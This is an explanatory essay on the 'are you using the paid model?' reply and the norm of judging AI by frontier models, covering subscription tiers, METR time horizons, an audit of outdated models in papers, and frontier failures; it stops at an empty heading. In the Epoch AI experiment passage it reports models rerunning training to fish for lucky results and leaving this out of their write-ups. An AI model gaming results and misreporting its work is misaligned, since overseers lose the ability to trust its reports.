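# "Are you using the paid model?": judging AI ability by the best current models

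## What the question asks and where it came from

"Are you using the paid model?" is a common reply to someone who reports that an AI system has failed at a task. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude each offer several AI models under one name, and free users usually get a weaker model than subscribers do. A failure by the weaker model may reveal little about the stronger one. The economist Tyler Cowen and Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, have both argued that people who judge AI need to take this gap seriously.

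An exchange from February 2025 is typical. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, gave the free version of ChatGPT some clerical tasks and described the results in *ChatGPT in Shambles* (2025). He asked for a table of the US states with population and income, and ChatGPT left out more than half of them. When he questioned this, it produced a longer list without Alaska. It then counted nine vowels in "British Columbia" (there are six) and treated h as a vowel. Marcus asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was really imminent if AI could not manage simple tables.

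A user of the forum LessWrong soon replied with a post titled *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. The user pointed out that Marcus's free account ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and gave the same requests to o1, a newer OpenAI model available for $20 a month. o1 listed all 50 states and added the extra column that Marcus had wanted. It also completed the vowel count, which the user tried on US states instead of Canadian provinces. One run of each request is weak evidence of reliability, and the user conceded that the tables probably still had some mistakes. But the results showed that a model on sale that week could do the tasks that ChatGPT had failed when Marcus tried them.

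Readers of Marcus's post also ran the test. One who had a ChatGPT subscription but used GPT-4o got a badly sorted table with states missing. Another reported that a newer OpenAI model produced a correct table on the first attempt. Someone asking only about payment would have accepted the subscriber's result, although it came from the same older model as Marcus's. The important fact is which model produced the table, and payment is only a rough guide to that.

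The rule behind the reply, called the frontier norm here, is that a claim about what AI can or cannot do should rest on how current frontier models perform, not on free tiers or older versions. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, but Cowen and Mollick mean models that the public can use. AI companies also have stronger models that they have not released, but outsiders cannot test those.

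The norm applies only to claims about capability, such as "AI cannot make a table of the states." "People who ask ChatGPT for a table often get a bad one" is a claim about ordinary use, which can reasonably be tested on the free version.

### What one product name can hide

The model's version is the most obvious thing that can differ, and versions go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. Someone who writes "I tried ChatGPT this autumn" could have used any of these models or a different one.

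Models also differ in size. Companies build them in families, and the smaller ones cost less to run and generally make more mistakes. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of its family, the default for free users. When The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described this as a restriction, OpenAI objected that Luna was better than the previous free model. The Decoder accepted this but maintained that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, and that many of them don't realize it because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT." Both were right, since OpenAI was comparing Luna with the previous free model and The Decoder was comparing it with the paid models available that same week. The second comparison is the one that matters for the frontier norm.

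On one measure, the gap between Luna and Sol, the larger model that subscribers got, is smaller than the argument might suggest. OpenAI's internal test used questions about finance, medicine and law, and counted answers with at least one factual error. Compared with the old free model, such answers fell by about 62 percent for Luna and 68 percent for Sol, so Luna still gave roughly a fifth more of them than Sol. The Decoder, however, found the difference hard to miss in its own testing. A small model probably comes closest to a large one on short factual questions.

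Reasoning mode, a setting in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers, can matter as much as the choice of model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Mollick noted that it came top of an independent ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis with reasoning set to high, but ranked below GPT-4.1, an older model, with reasoning set to minimal. ChatGPT chose the setting for most users. Mollick therefore complained that people who asked GPT-5 a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes "one of the worst AIs available", possibly within one conversation, a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. The free tier now has a "Think" button, but it only gives Luna longer to reason and does not switch to a larger model.

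A harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools, files and a computer and carry out many steps. It can greatly affect what a model is able to produce. In *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*, Mollick (2026) considered Google's Gemini 3 Pro as good a model as its rivals, but when he asked for spreadsheets and slides, the Gemini website could make neither, while ChatGPT and Claude made both. A paying Gemini subscriber could therefore have used a frontier model and still wrongly concluded that AI cannot make a spreadsheet. Professional AI testers call the choice of prompt, settings, tools and harness elicitation, because it determines how much of a model's ability the tester draws out.

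Finally, usage limits determine how long a subscriber can use the best model before having to wait, pay more or switch to a weaker one. Notebookcheck reported that in September 2026, subscribers who paid OpenAI $100 a month could send its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, 50 messages a week in the ordinary chat window, while those who paid $200 could send 200.

The table shows what each plan included in late 2026. The ChatGPT rows describe October and draw on OpenAI's release notes and Notebookcheck. The Claude rows describe late November and early December and draw on Anthropic's comparison of its plans and its *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Claude's models, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable.

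| Plan | Models in ordinary chat | Access to the strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | GPT-6 Luna | No Astra in chat |
| ChatGPT Plus (about $20 a month) | GPT-6 Sol | Astra only in the agent products, Work and Codex, in limited amounts |
| ChatGPT Pro ($100, $200 or $500) | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Astra in chat and in the agent products, within limits |
| Claude Free | Haiku and Sonnet | No Fable, no Opus, and no Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) |
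| Claude Pro (about $20 a month) | Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Fable for an extra charge per use |
| Claude Max and Ultra | All four | Fable for up to half of the weekly allowance |

Two rows show why the question about payment should not be taken literally. ChatGPT Go is a paid plan, but its subscribers chat with the same model as free users. A Claude Pro subscriber can truthfully say they are paying without ever having used Fable.

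### How the norm took shape

Mollick was making the point by the end of 2023, when OpenAI kept GPT-4, its best model, for subscribers and gave everyone else an older one. In a remark that Willison (2023) quoted that December, Mollick said that when he asked audiences for a show of hands, almost everyone had used free ChatGPT and almost no one had used GPT-4. He increasingly thought that OpenAI's decision to make the "bad" AI free was keeping most people from seeing why a minority found AI so important. By March 2024 he estimated that in every group he spoke to, including one of accomplished people in Silicon Valley, far fewer than 20 percent had tried a GPT-4-class model, and fewer than 5 percent had spent the ten hours he thought it took to get to know one.

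These percentages are a speaker's impressions of his own audiences, so they are weak evidence. The remark was also milder than the later norm, because Mollick was explaining why people disagreed about AI and did not propose ignoring anybody.

The gap he described then narrowed for a time, because OpenAI opened GPT-4o to free users during 2024. Mollick still listed it among the recent frontier models that November. In December OpenAI released the full version of o1, which reasons at length before answering, to subscribers only. By February the LessWrong reply to Marcus called the release date of GPT-4o "an eternity behind the frontier". A critic who had tested GPT-4o in November, when it still counted as a frontier model, would have needed to start again in under three months.

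In the same month as the Marcus exchange, Cowen published *o1 pro* on the blog Marginal Revolution. o1 pro was a version of o1 that OpenAI sold for $200 a month. Cowen called it the smartest "knowledge entity" yet released to the public, with the possible exception of Deep Research, a newer OpenAI tool. He found it very hard to think of an economics question that it could not answer, unless he made the question artificial, and he expected it to beat him and all of his readers on an economics test. He wrote that if readers were not familiar with o1 pro, their observations about the shortcomings of AI models "should be discounted rather severely."

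The post reports no test. Its evidence is Cowen's own heavy daily use, mostly in a field where he is well placed to spot a bad answer, plus a similar opinion from the physicist Adam Brown. That is decent evidence about economics questions and weak evidence about, say, filling in expense reports. (Cowen went further in April 2025 and called OpenAI's next model, o3, AGI.)

Mollick's own advice remained more forgiving: he wrote in an autumn 2025 guide in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that free tools were often fine for what most people did with them. He recommended a $20 plan for serious use, which he thought was enough for the vast majority, and the $200 plans only for people with complex technical and coding needs. But he warned that paying users still had to select the better model themselves, because the default setting often gave them a weaker one.

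Mollick came closest to the title question in his February 2026 guide. When someone posts an example of an AI "doing something stupid," he wrote, it is often because they are using a free model or have not selected a smarter one. He said companies tune their free models for chat, which makes them fast and pleasant to talk to but much less accurate. He gave no count of such posts, so "often" is his impression, though a plausible one given how many people use the free versions. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer made a similar complaint in an essay that month, as did the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in a thread in April.

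In his guide of July 23, 2026, again in One Useful Thing, Mollick now based his advice on what was at stake. For a recipe or a letter, any free model was good enough. For a second opinion on a medical or legal matter, readers should use the most advanced model they could get, with its reasoning set to high. For real work they needed an agent, meaning a strong model in a harness that gives it a computer. Mollick had given OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the full text of his next book, already professionally edited and proofread. In 30 minutes the agent checked 195 references and returned pages of notes. He found no errors in the notes, though he thought many were nitpicking. Someone who had used only a chat window, free or paid, would have had little basis for judging whether AI could do this. Willison (2026) observed that Mollick's guide had been all about chat only a year earlier.

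According to the July guide, the $20 plans already included limited use of agents, and the more expensive plans were "mostly buying you more hours of AI labor, not smarter AI." In early 2025, by contrast, the best model cost $200 a month and $20 subscribers could not use it at all. The word "mostly" is necessary because price still affected which models a plan included as standard. Anthropic had removed Fable from the $20 plan's standard allowance four days before the guide appeared, and that autumn OpenAI kept Astra out of the $20 plan's chat window. A $20 subscriber could still use both models by paying extra or through the agent products. The three Pro plans that OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* describes fit Mollick's account better, since they differ mainly in how much use they include and, at $500, in speed.

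### Evidence and speakers

Mollick's remarks and Cowen's sentence support two different rules, and people who invoke the norm tend to slide between them.

The rule about evidence is to name the model, its settings, the harness and the date, and then to weigh the result by how close these were to the frontier. Marcus's test does fairly well by this rule, because he said he had used the unpaid version, which let the LessWrong writer work out which model it was. His tables count fully as evidence of what free ChatGPT did, but very little as evidence of what AI could do in February 2025. The rule applies regardless of who Marcus is or what else he has tried.

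Cowen's sentence is a rule for judging speakers, which is to discount what they say about AI's failings if they have not used the best model. The shortcut has some merit, because nobody has time to check every anecdote, and a person who has never seen the strongest model work may not know which failures are still worth reporting. One commenter under Marcus's post listed prizes in mathematics contests, dismissed AI as an index to written material, and added, "I've never given a prompt. I doubt I ever will." Most readers would reasonably discount that opinion.

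But the two rules can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a researcher has never paid for a chatbot but writes a careful summary of other people's tests of frontier models. The summary counts under the rule about evidence but not under the rule about speakers. The reverse is true when a $200 subscriber reports a failure without noticing that ChatGPT had switched to a weaker model.

Cowen's version also discounts only observations about shortcomings, so it does not discount the opinion of someone who has used only free ChatGPT and thinks it brilliant. This is partly reasonable, because a stronger model can usually do what a weaker one can. But that reasoning does not support enthusiasts' larger claims, such as that an AI can be trusted to do a job unsupervised. Under the rule about evidence, enthusiasts making such claims must give the same details as critics.

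## The case for judging by the best current model

Taken literally, "AI cannot do X" is a claim about every existing AI system, so one system that does X refutes it, even if all the others fail. A failure is direct evidence only about the system that failed, and how strongly it supports the general claim depends on which system that was.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that Anna thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the best current model can do some task. She then watches a weak model fail at it. Weak models fail at 99 percent of the tasks that are beyond the best model, but also at 80 percent of the tasks that the best model can do. So her confidence that the task is beyond the best model should rise only from 50 to 55 percent. If she instead watches the best model fail, and it fails at only 10 percent of the tasks it can do, her confidence should rise to 91 percent.

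Most of the difference comes from the 80 percent. If the weak model could do nearly everything the best one can, its failures would be almost as informative as the best model's. The frontier norm therefore matters most for tasks where models differ a lot, and less for tasks like short factual questions.

A success is limited evidence too. It proves that AI can do X at least once, but people who say "AI can do X" usually mean that it will do X when they ask.

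### Sumner's oil question

In December 2024 Cowen called o1 a very good economist and challenged his readers to stump it. The economist Scott Sumner took up the challenge on Econlib. He could not find o1, so he used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked readers to try o1 for him.

Sumner asked what happens to the quantities of oil consumed and produced if the price of oil rises and the market stays in equilibrium. It's a trick question because the answer depends on why the price rose. If demand increased, both quantities go up, and if supply decreased, both go down. Economists call the mistake of answering without knowing the cause "reasoning from a price change." GPT-4o mini made this mistake and stuck to it through several hints. It eventually told Sumner that buyers wanted less oil and sellers offered more, but that the market was in equilibrium, which is a contradiction. Sumner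 wrote that AIs reminded him of a student who has memorized a great deal but cannot see the essence of a problem.

Three readers then reported that o1 got the question right, and Sumner updated his post to say so. One of the readers also tried o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, which took a couple of seconds to give the same wrong answer as GPT-4o mini, while o1 took 16 seconds. Sumner did most of what one could ask by naming his model and inviting a retest, but he was wrong to generalize about "AIs" before the retest came in.

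The wording of the question also mattered. A reader named Vaidas Urba added a sentence asking the model to avoid the fallacy, and GPT-4o gave a perfect answer in three tries out of four and a good one in the fourth. He didn't report how GPT-4o did without the extra sentence, but another reader saw Claude get the question wrong and then correct itself when he told it that it was reasoning from a price change. So at least some of the weaker models could apply the relevant economics but didn't do so unprompted. That is a defect, because a user who knows which fallacy to warn against hardly needs the answer. Still, a tester who tries only one wording will miss some of what a model can do.

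Three correct answers refute the claim "AI cannot answer this question," but they do not show that o1 is reliable. If o1 got the question right only 37 percent of the time, it would still get three in a row about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard three successes do not rule out a rate that low. By the same standard, establishing 99 percent reliability would take about 300 successes without a failure. These calculations also assume that readers would have posted a failure by o1 as readily as a success.

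Sumner also criticized o1 itself. Cowen had asked it for an essay on why economists find inflation so hard to predict, and why that had made them reject monetarism, the view that the money supply largely drives prices. Sumner thought the result was mostly clichés. o1 attributed the loosening link between money and prices to shifts in the velocity of money, shadow banking and global finance. But velocity is the ratio of total spending to the money supply, so it is itself the link, and shadow banking and global finance are possible reasons for it to change. o1 also omitted interest on bank reserves and near-zero interest rates, which Sumner considered the key point. He concluded that o1 was not a good economist.

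"Use a better model" is a poor reply to this, because Sumner was judging the model that Cowen had recommended. Urba replied more persuasively that Cowen's prompt had in effect asked for an editorial with a predetermined conclusion. Urba asked o1 for the five best arguments on each side of a similar thesis about market monetarism, Sumner's own school, followed by a verdict. This fairer prompt produced a better essay, which concluded that the theory should not be discarded. Sumner said that it was better than many economics students would manage, but that he could do much better on both sides. The frontier norm gives no reason to dismiss his judgment of AI as it stood in December 2024.

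### How quickly an impression ages

The date matters because models change fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

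With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year and a little more than threefold in six months. So someone who last tried the best model six months ago used one that could handle tasks about a third as long as today's best model can. In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. At either rate, a year-old impression of AI's software skills is nearly worthless.

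The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

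However, ten times the horizon does not mean ten times the ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was a much easier step than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Succeeding "half the time" can also mean very different results on different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who picked a task that GPT-5 always failed could have rerun it all day and still badly underestimated the model's ability on other tasks of that length. This can happen with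 any frontier model, so even a failure that satisfies the norm is mainly evidence about that task and ones much like it.

People who follow the subject closely also find it hard to keep their impressions current. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. The new estimate was very rough, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, using a new and harder set of tasks. Results from the two sets aren't strictly comparable, but her January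 guess looks better now than it did to her in March.

Progress has been even greater on the Remote Labor Index, which covers broader work than METR's software tasks. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The claim that AI agents fail at nearly all such work was true in October 2025 but no longer is.

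Anthropic's comparison also included two other leading paid models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and both scored about 21 percent. A ChatGPT subscriber could be paying $200 a month for Astra and still be using a model with half of Fable's score on this test. "A paid model" is therefore too vague a description to show how capable someone's model is. Even Fable fell short of the human standard on more than half of the projects.

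### Gains that subscribers may not notice

Karpathy's April 2026 thread offers two explanations for why people disagree so much about AI, and those who quote it to support judging AI by the best current models need to consider both.

Karpathy thought one reason people misjudge AI is that many tried free ChatGPT at some point the year before and let it shape their views too much. He mentioned the viral videos of ChatGPT's voice mode fumbling a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Willison (2026), who quoted Karpathy's thread, pointed out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, though people naturally expect the AI they can talk with to be the smartest. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, voice mode gave April 2024, which suggested a model from the time of GPT-4o.

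The other explanation is that the recent gains are concentrated in technical work, so even people who pay $200 a month may not see them. Karpathy gave two causes. First, AI companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the result, for instance by running tests on code. Essays and advice have no comparable check. Second, businesses will pay the most for technical work, so the companies put more of their effort there. People who use coding agents professionally have watched them do days of work in an hour or so, while people who ask for advice and help with writing have seen much less change. Karpathy thought the two groups were "speaking past each other."

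METR's November update fits this fairly well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR found exponential growth in other domains too, though with very different horizons. So I would not conclude that models aren't improving outside programming, and neither did Karpathy.

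A subscriber who finds that the newest model writes letters no better than last year's may be right, and a more expensive plan would not change that. An afternoon with a coding agent might change the subscriber's view of AI in general, but it would not show that they were wrong about letters.

### What academic papers test

Researchers should find it easier than casual users to test the right model and report which one they used. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked whether researchers do both. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models or products such as ChatGPT, and found 112,303 candidates. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and gave a numerical result. They labeled a sample by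 hand to check the screening model's accuracy.

To measure how good the tested models were, Gringras and Salahshoor used an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch collects models' scores on many benchmarks and jointly estimates how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is. This lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks, since a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from that of the strongest model available to the public at the time of the test.

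The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers where one could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the median paper was about ten months behind on the day of the test, before any delay in publication. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, because researchers moved to better models at only about two-thirds of the frontier's pace.

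These figures depend heavily on a guess, because only 18.4 percent of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. The table shows the median gap under other assumptions. The last column converts points to months at 12.5 points a year.

| Assumed test date | Median gap (points) | Roughly, in months |
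|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 | 14 |
| 180 days earlier | 10.45 | 10 |
| 365 days earlier | 3.83 | 4 |
| No assumption: only the 746 papers that state a date | 3.52 | 3 |

The last row needs no guesswork, but researchers who state the date may also choose models more carefully. The typical lag could plausibly be anything from three months to a year. The gap grew by at least 1.83 points a year under every assumption.

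Some papers were much further behind. GPT-4o, the model that Marcus complained about in February 2025, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older. Most of those papers said only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5, so some of them probably used a better model. When they interpreted the name by date instead, the overall median gap fell to 9.01 points.

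Testing an old model would do little harm if papers limited their conclusions to that model. But an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of this rose by 23 percent a year. Few papers gave readers the details they needed to correct for this. Of the 1,044 abstracts about models with a reasoning mode, 23 (2.2 percent) stated whether it was on, compared with 21.2 percent of full texts.

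Gringras and Salahshoor also looked at tier, measuring how much better a model each paper's researchers could have used from the same family. Among the 4,014 papers where a stronger sibling was available and had come out within 90 days of the tested model, the median difference was 12.63 points. This number deserves little weight. It had to be positive because they included only papers with a stronger sibling, and 2,588 of the papers involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They dated those two models exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54. On another index, from Artificial Analysis, the median difference was zero.

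They had also expected papers with negative conclusions to lag further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no sign of this. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers, and the uncertainty range included zero. Favorable papers were about as far behind, so the audit doesn't support the idea that academic critics of AI get their results by testing especially outdated models.

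Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A 2026 test in which GPT-4o fails at some legal task is not good evidence that the AI of 2026 fails at it. That conclusion could still be correct, and giving the same task to a current frontier model would test it.

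## The case for judging by the AI that people use

Testing a frontier model is the right way to find out what AI can do, but many people who complain about AI want to know how well the AI that people actually use performs. For example, a hospital that wants to find out whether its patients get bad medical advice from chatbots needs to test the chatbots those patients use. Even if the best model would have advised them well, that doesn't help them if hardly any of them use it.

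"AI can spot a dangerous drug interaction" is a claim about capability, "people who ask a chatbot about their pills often get a wrong answer" is a claim about use, and "chatbots have cut the number of accidental overdoses" is a claim about effect, which depends on what people do with the answers. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. Critics of the frontier norm are most persuasive when someone answers a claim about use or effect with "you should have tried a better model."

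### What most people use

Most people who use AI do not pay for it. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans put the paying share of ChatGPT's users at 5 percent. In June, New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers, which fits Evans's figure, given the 800 to 900 million weekly users he counted in February. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, thought the number of subscribers could quadruple, but even then roughly three in four users would be on the free tier.

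About 3 percent of US households were paying for AI in February, according to the Bank of America Institute's analysis of the bank's customer transactions. That figure leaves out subscriptions that employers and universities buy, so the free tier is a good stand-in for what people use at home but not at the office.

To measure harm, testers need to choose the right model and also find out whether people catch its errors. In a Yale study that Axios described in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, first-year medical students revised their clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long the patient had had a symptom, but the students' finished notes generally stayed as good as before. A group that checks less carefully could do much worse with the same drafts. Axios also raised the possibility that people will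 stop checking as AI becomes more accurate. If they do, a better model might reduce harm by less than its error rate suggests.

Defenders of the norm can grant nearly all of this. Mollick does, writing in *An Opinionated Guide to Using AI Right Now* that free tools are often fine. Defenders can fairly ask that a study of free ChatGPT name the version and date, and limit its conclusions to free ChatGPT. OpenAI changed the default for free users in August 2026, so a study from that spring describes a product they no longer get.

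Evans had a different complaint, about OpenAI's talk of a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. He thought this was a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning that it doesn't yet meet a need people have often enough. His evidence was that 80 percent of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of under three a day. He argued that a better model may not help someone who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, and that a chatbot may be the wrong product for them.

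These figures count against the assumption that people who are unimpressed by AI would change their minds if they tried a better model. Some surely would, and Evans allowed for that, but a person can correctly believe that AI is very capable and still have no daily use for it. The figures can't show that the models are weak, and Evans didn't say they were.

### Faster coding, few more releases

More capable AI can have a limited effect even among enthusiastic users with good tools. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on which AI tools each developer used. Autocomplete raised commits (saved changes to code) by 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan's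 account of the study, these gains led to only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

Their explanation is that people remain the bottleneck in the rest of the process. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at a low 0.25. A standard production formula can illustrate what this implies. Its two inputs are coding and the human work around it, weighted so that 180 percent more coding yields 30 percent more releases. With an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited coding would raise releases by only about 33 percent. The formula is much simpler than a real software company, but it shows how the newest agent can be astonishing while the app stores look much the same.

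The ceiling holds only while people do the rest of the work. A stronger model might also take over some of the testing and reviewing, and the old estimate would no longer apply. The size of the effect also depends on the tool. A study that covered only autocomplete would have reported a 40 percent gain in commits and missed most of the increase.

The choice of model matters too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot used only one task, which a computer can easily score, so the difference may be smaller in other work. Still, even when the question is about AI's effects, such as its effect on jobs, a researcher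 who uses last year's model may get a badly outdated answer.

### How far behind is the free version?

Another objection is that the gap between free and paid AI is smaller than the norm's defenders claim. In his February 2026 essay, Shumer wrote that the free version was "over a year behind what paying users have access to." Jared Newman called this "provably false" in Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026). He argued that the state of the art was still free and that people could learn a lot about AI without a subscription. He granted that paying might make sense for someone who kept running into specific frustrations with the free versions.

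Newman was right about the age of the models. OpenAI had given free users GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025, six months before Shumer wrote. By February they could send a limited number of messages to GPT-5.2, which was about two months old. Shumer told his readers to pay for that same ChatGPT model, though subscribers got much more of it and could choose a longer reasoning mode. In June, according to New England Public Media, free users could send ChatGPT's default model ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a weaker one, while $20 subscribers could send up to 1,280 a day.

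But Shumer's essay was mostly about agents. In the extracts that Cramer (2026) reposted in *Free AI Reputed to be Inferior to Paid AI*, Shumer describes asking for an app, leaving for four hours and returning to find it finished. Nobody would see that from ten messages in a chat window. Shumer would have been much harder to refute if he had written that free users were missing most of what had changed in the past year.

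The answer is different now, because ChatGPT stopped offering the state of the art for free in August, when Luna became the free default. Free users still aren't "over a year behind" by release date, since GPT-6 Luna, which they had by October, came out on the same day as the larger GPT-6 Sol. Evans had expected OpenAI to use advertising partly to give free users its most powerful models, but so far that hasn't happened.

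### When frontier models fail

A critic can follow the norm exactly and still find plenty wrong. A well-known example from 2025 involves Cowen himself, though it is weaker than it first looked.

Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that in the 1880s Berthold Lasker, brother of the chess champion Emanuel Lasker, developed what was later called Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. He linked to an answer from o3, which he had called AGI that April. Marcus attacked that label in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. David Barry checked o3's sources, found them unspecified or invented, and accused Cowen of spreading misinformation. Cowen replied that the claim was in the third volume of a biography of Emanuel Lasker, which he had at home.

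Barry got hold of the book, which says that Berthold championed the idea in a Berlin café in the 1880s, though he wasn't the first to have it. In *Partial retraction of 'Misinformation on Marginal Revolution'*, Barry accepted that this was close enough to what Cowen had written and withdrew the accusation. But he stood by his finding that the o3 text was "littered with errors and references that do not exist."

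The sentence on Cowen's blog was therefore roughly true, and the errors were on the page it linked to. GPT-5, a newer model, did not settle the matter either. Mann (2025) records in *Spreading misinformation by trusting ChatGPT* that Barry's original post ended with GPT-5's advice to treat the story about Berthold as a rumor. One answer from o3 is not evidence about the models of late 2026, but it does show that a heavy user of the best models can pass on a page of invented references without noticing, or without minding.

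A much stronger example comes from Epoch AI, whose capability index the "Frontier Lag" audit used. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and asked it to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. The benchmark was SDPO, a recent technique by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

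On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the starting method. But it made training much slower. After accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains from merely repeating runs, Epoch put the figure at 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely, and their working notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. Anyone relying on the write-ups would have thought that both models had succeeded.

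GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch published, and both did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra even searched for "SDPO" in the code it was given. Both still fell short of the original result, which suggests that carrying out an idea is also hard for them.

The experiment covers a single, successful human discovery. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too, so this was a hard test. But defenders of the norm can't dismiss the failure, because the testers used frontier models, gave them a large budget and reported the details. Prime Intellect, an AI company, got a similar result when it asked 18 models to train a small language model in fewer steps. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.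 A tester who used only a weak model would have underestimated the best models, but would have been right that none of them invented anything fundamental.

Results on ordinary office work are similar. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, by the same standards as people's work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models, including the two in its title, all fell short of the standard for an employee. A chart or plan that scores 65 percent may lack something essential and be unusable, so the score is not the share of work that is ready to use.

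### Who gains from the norm

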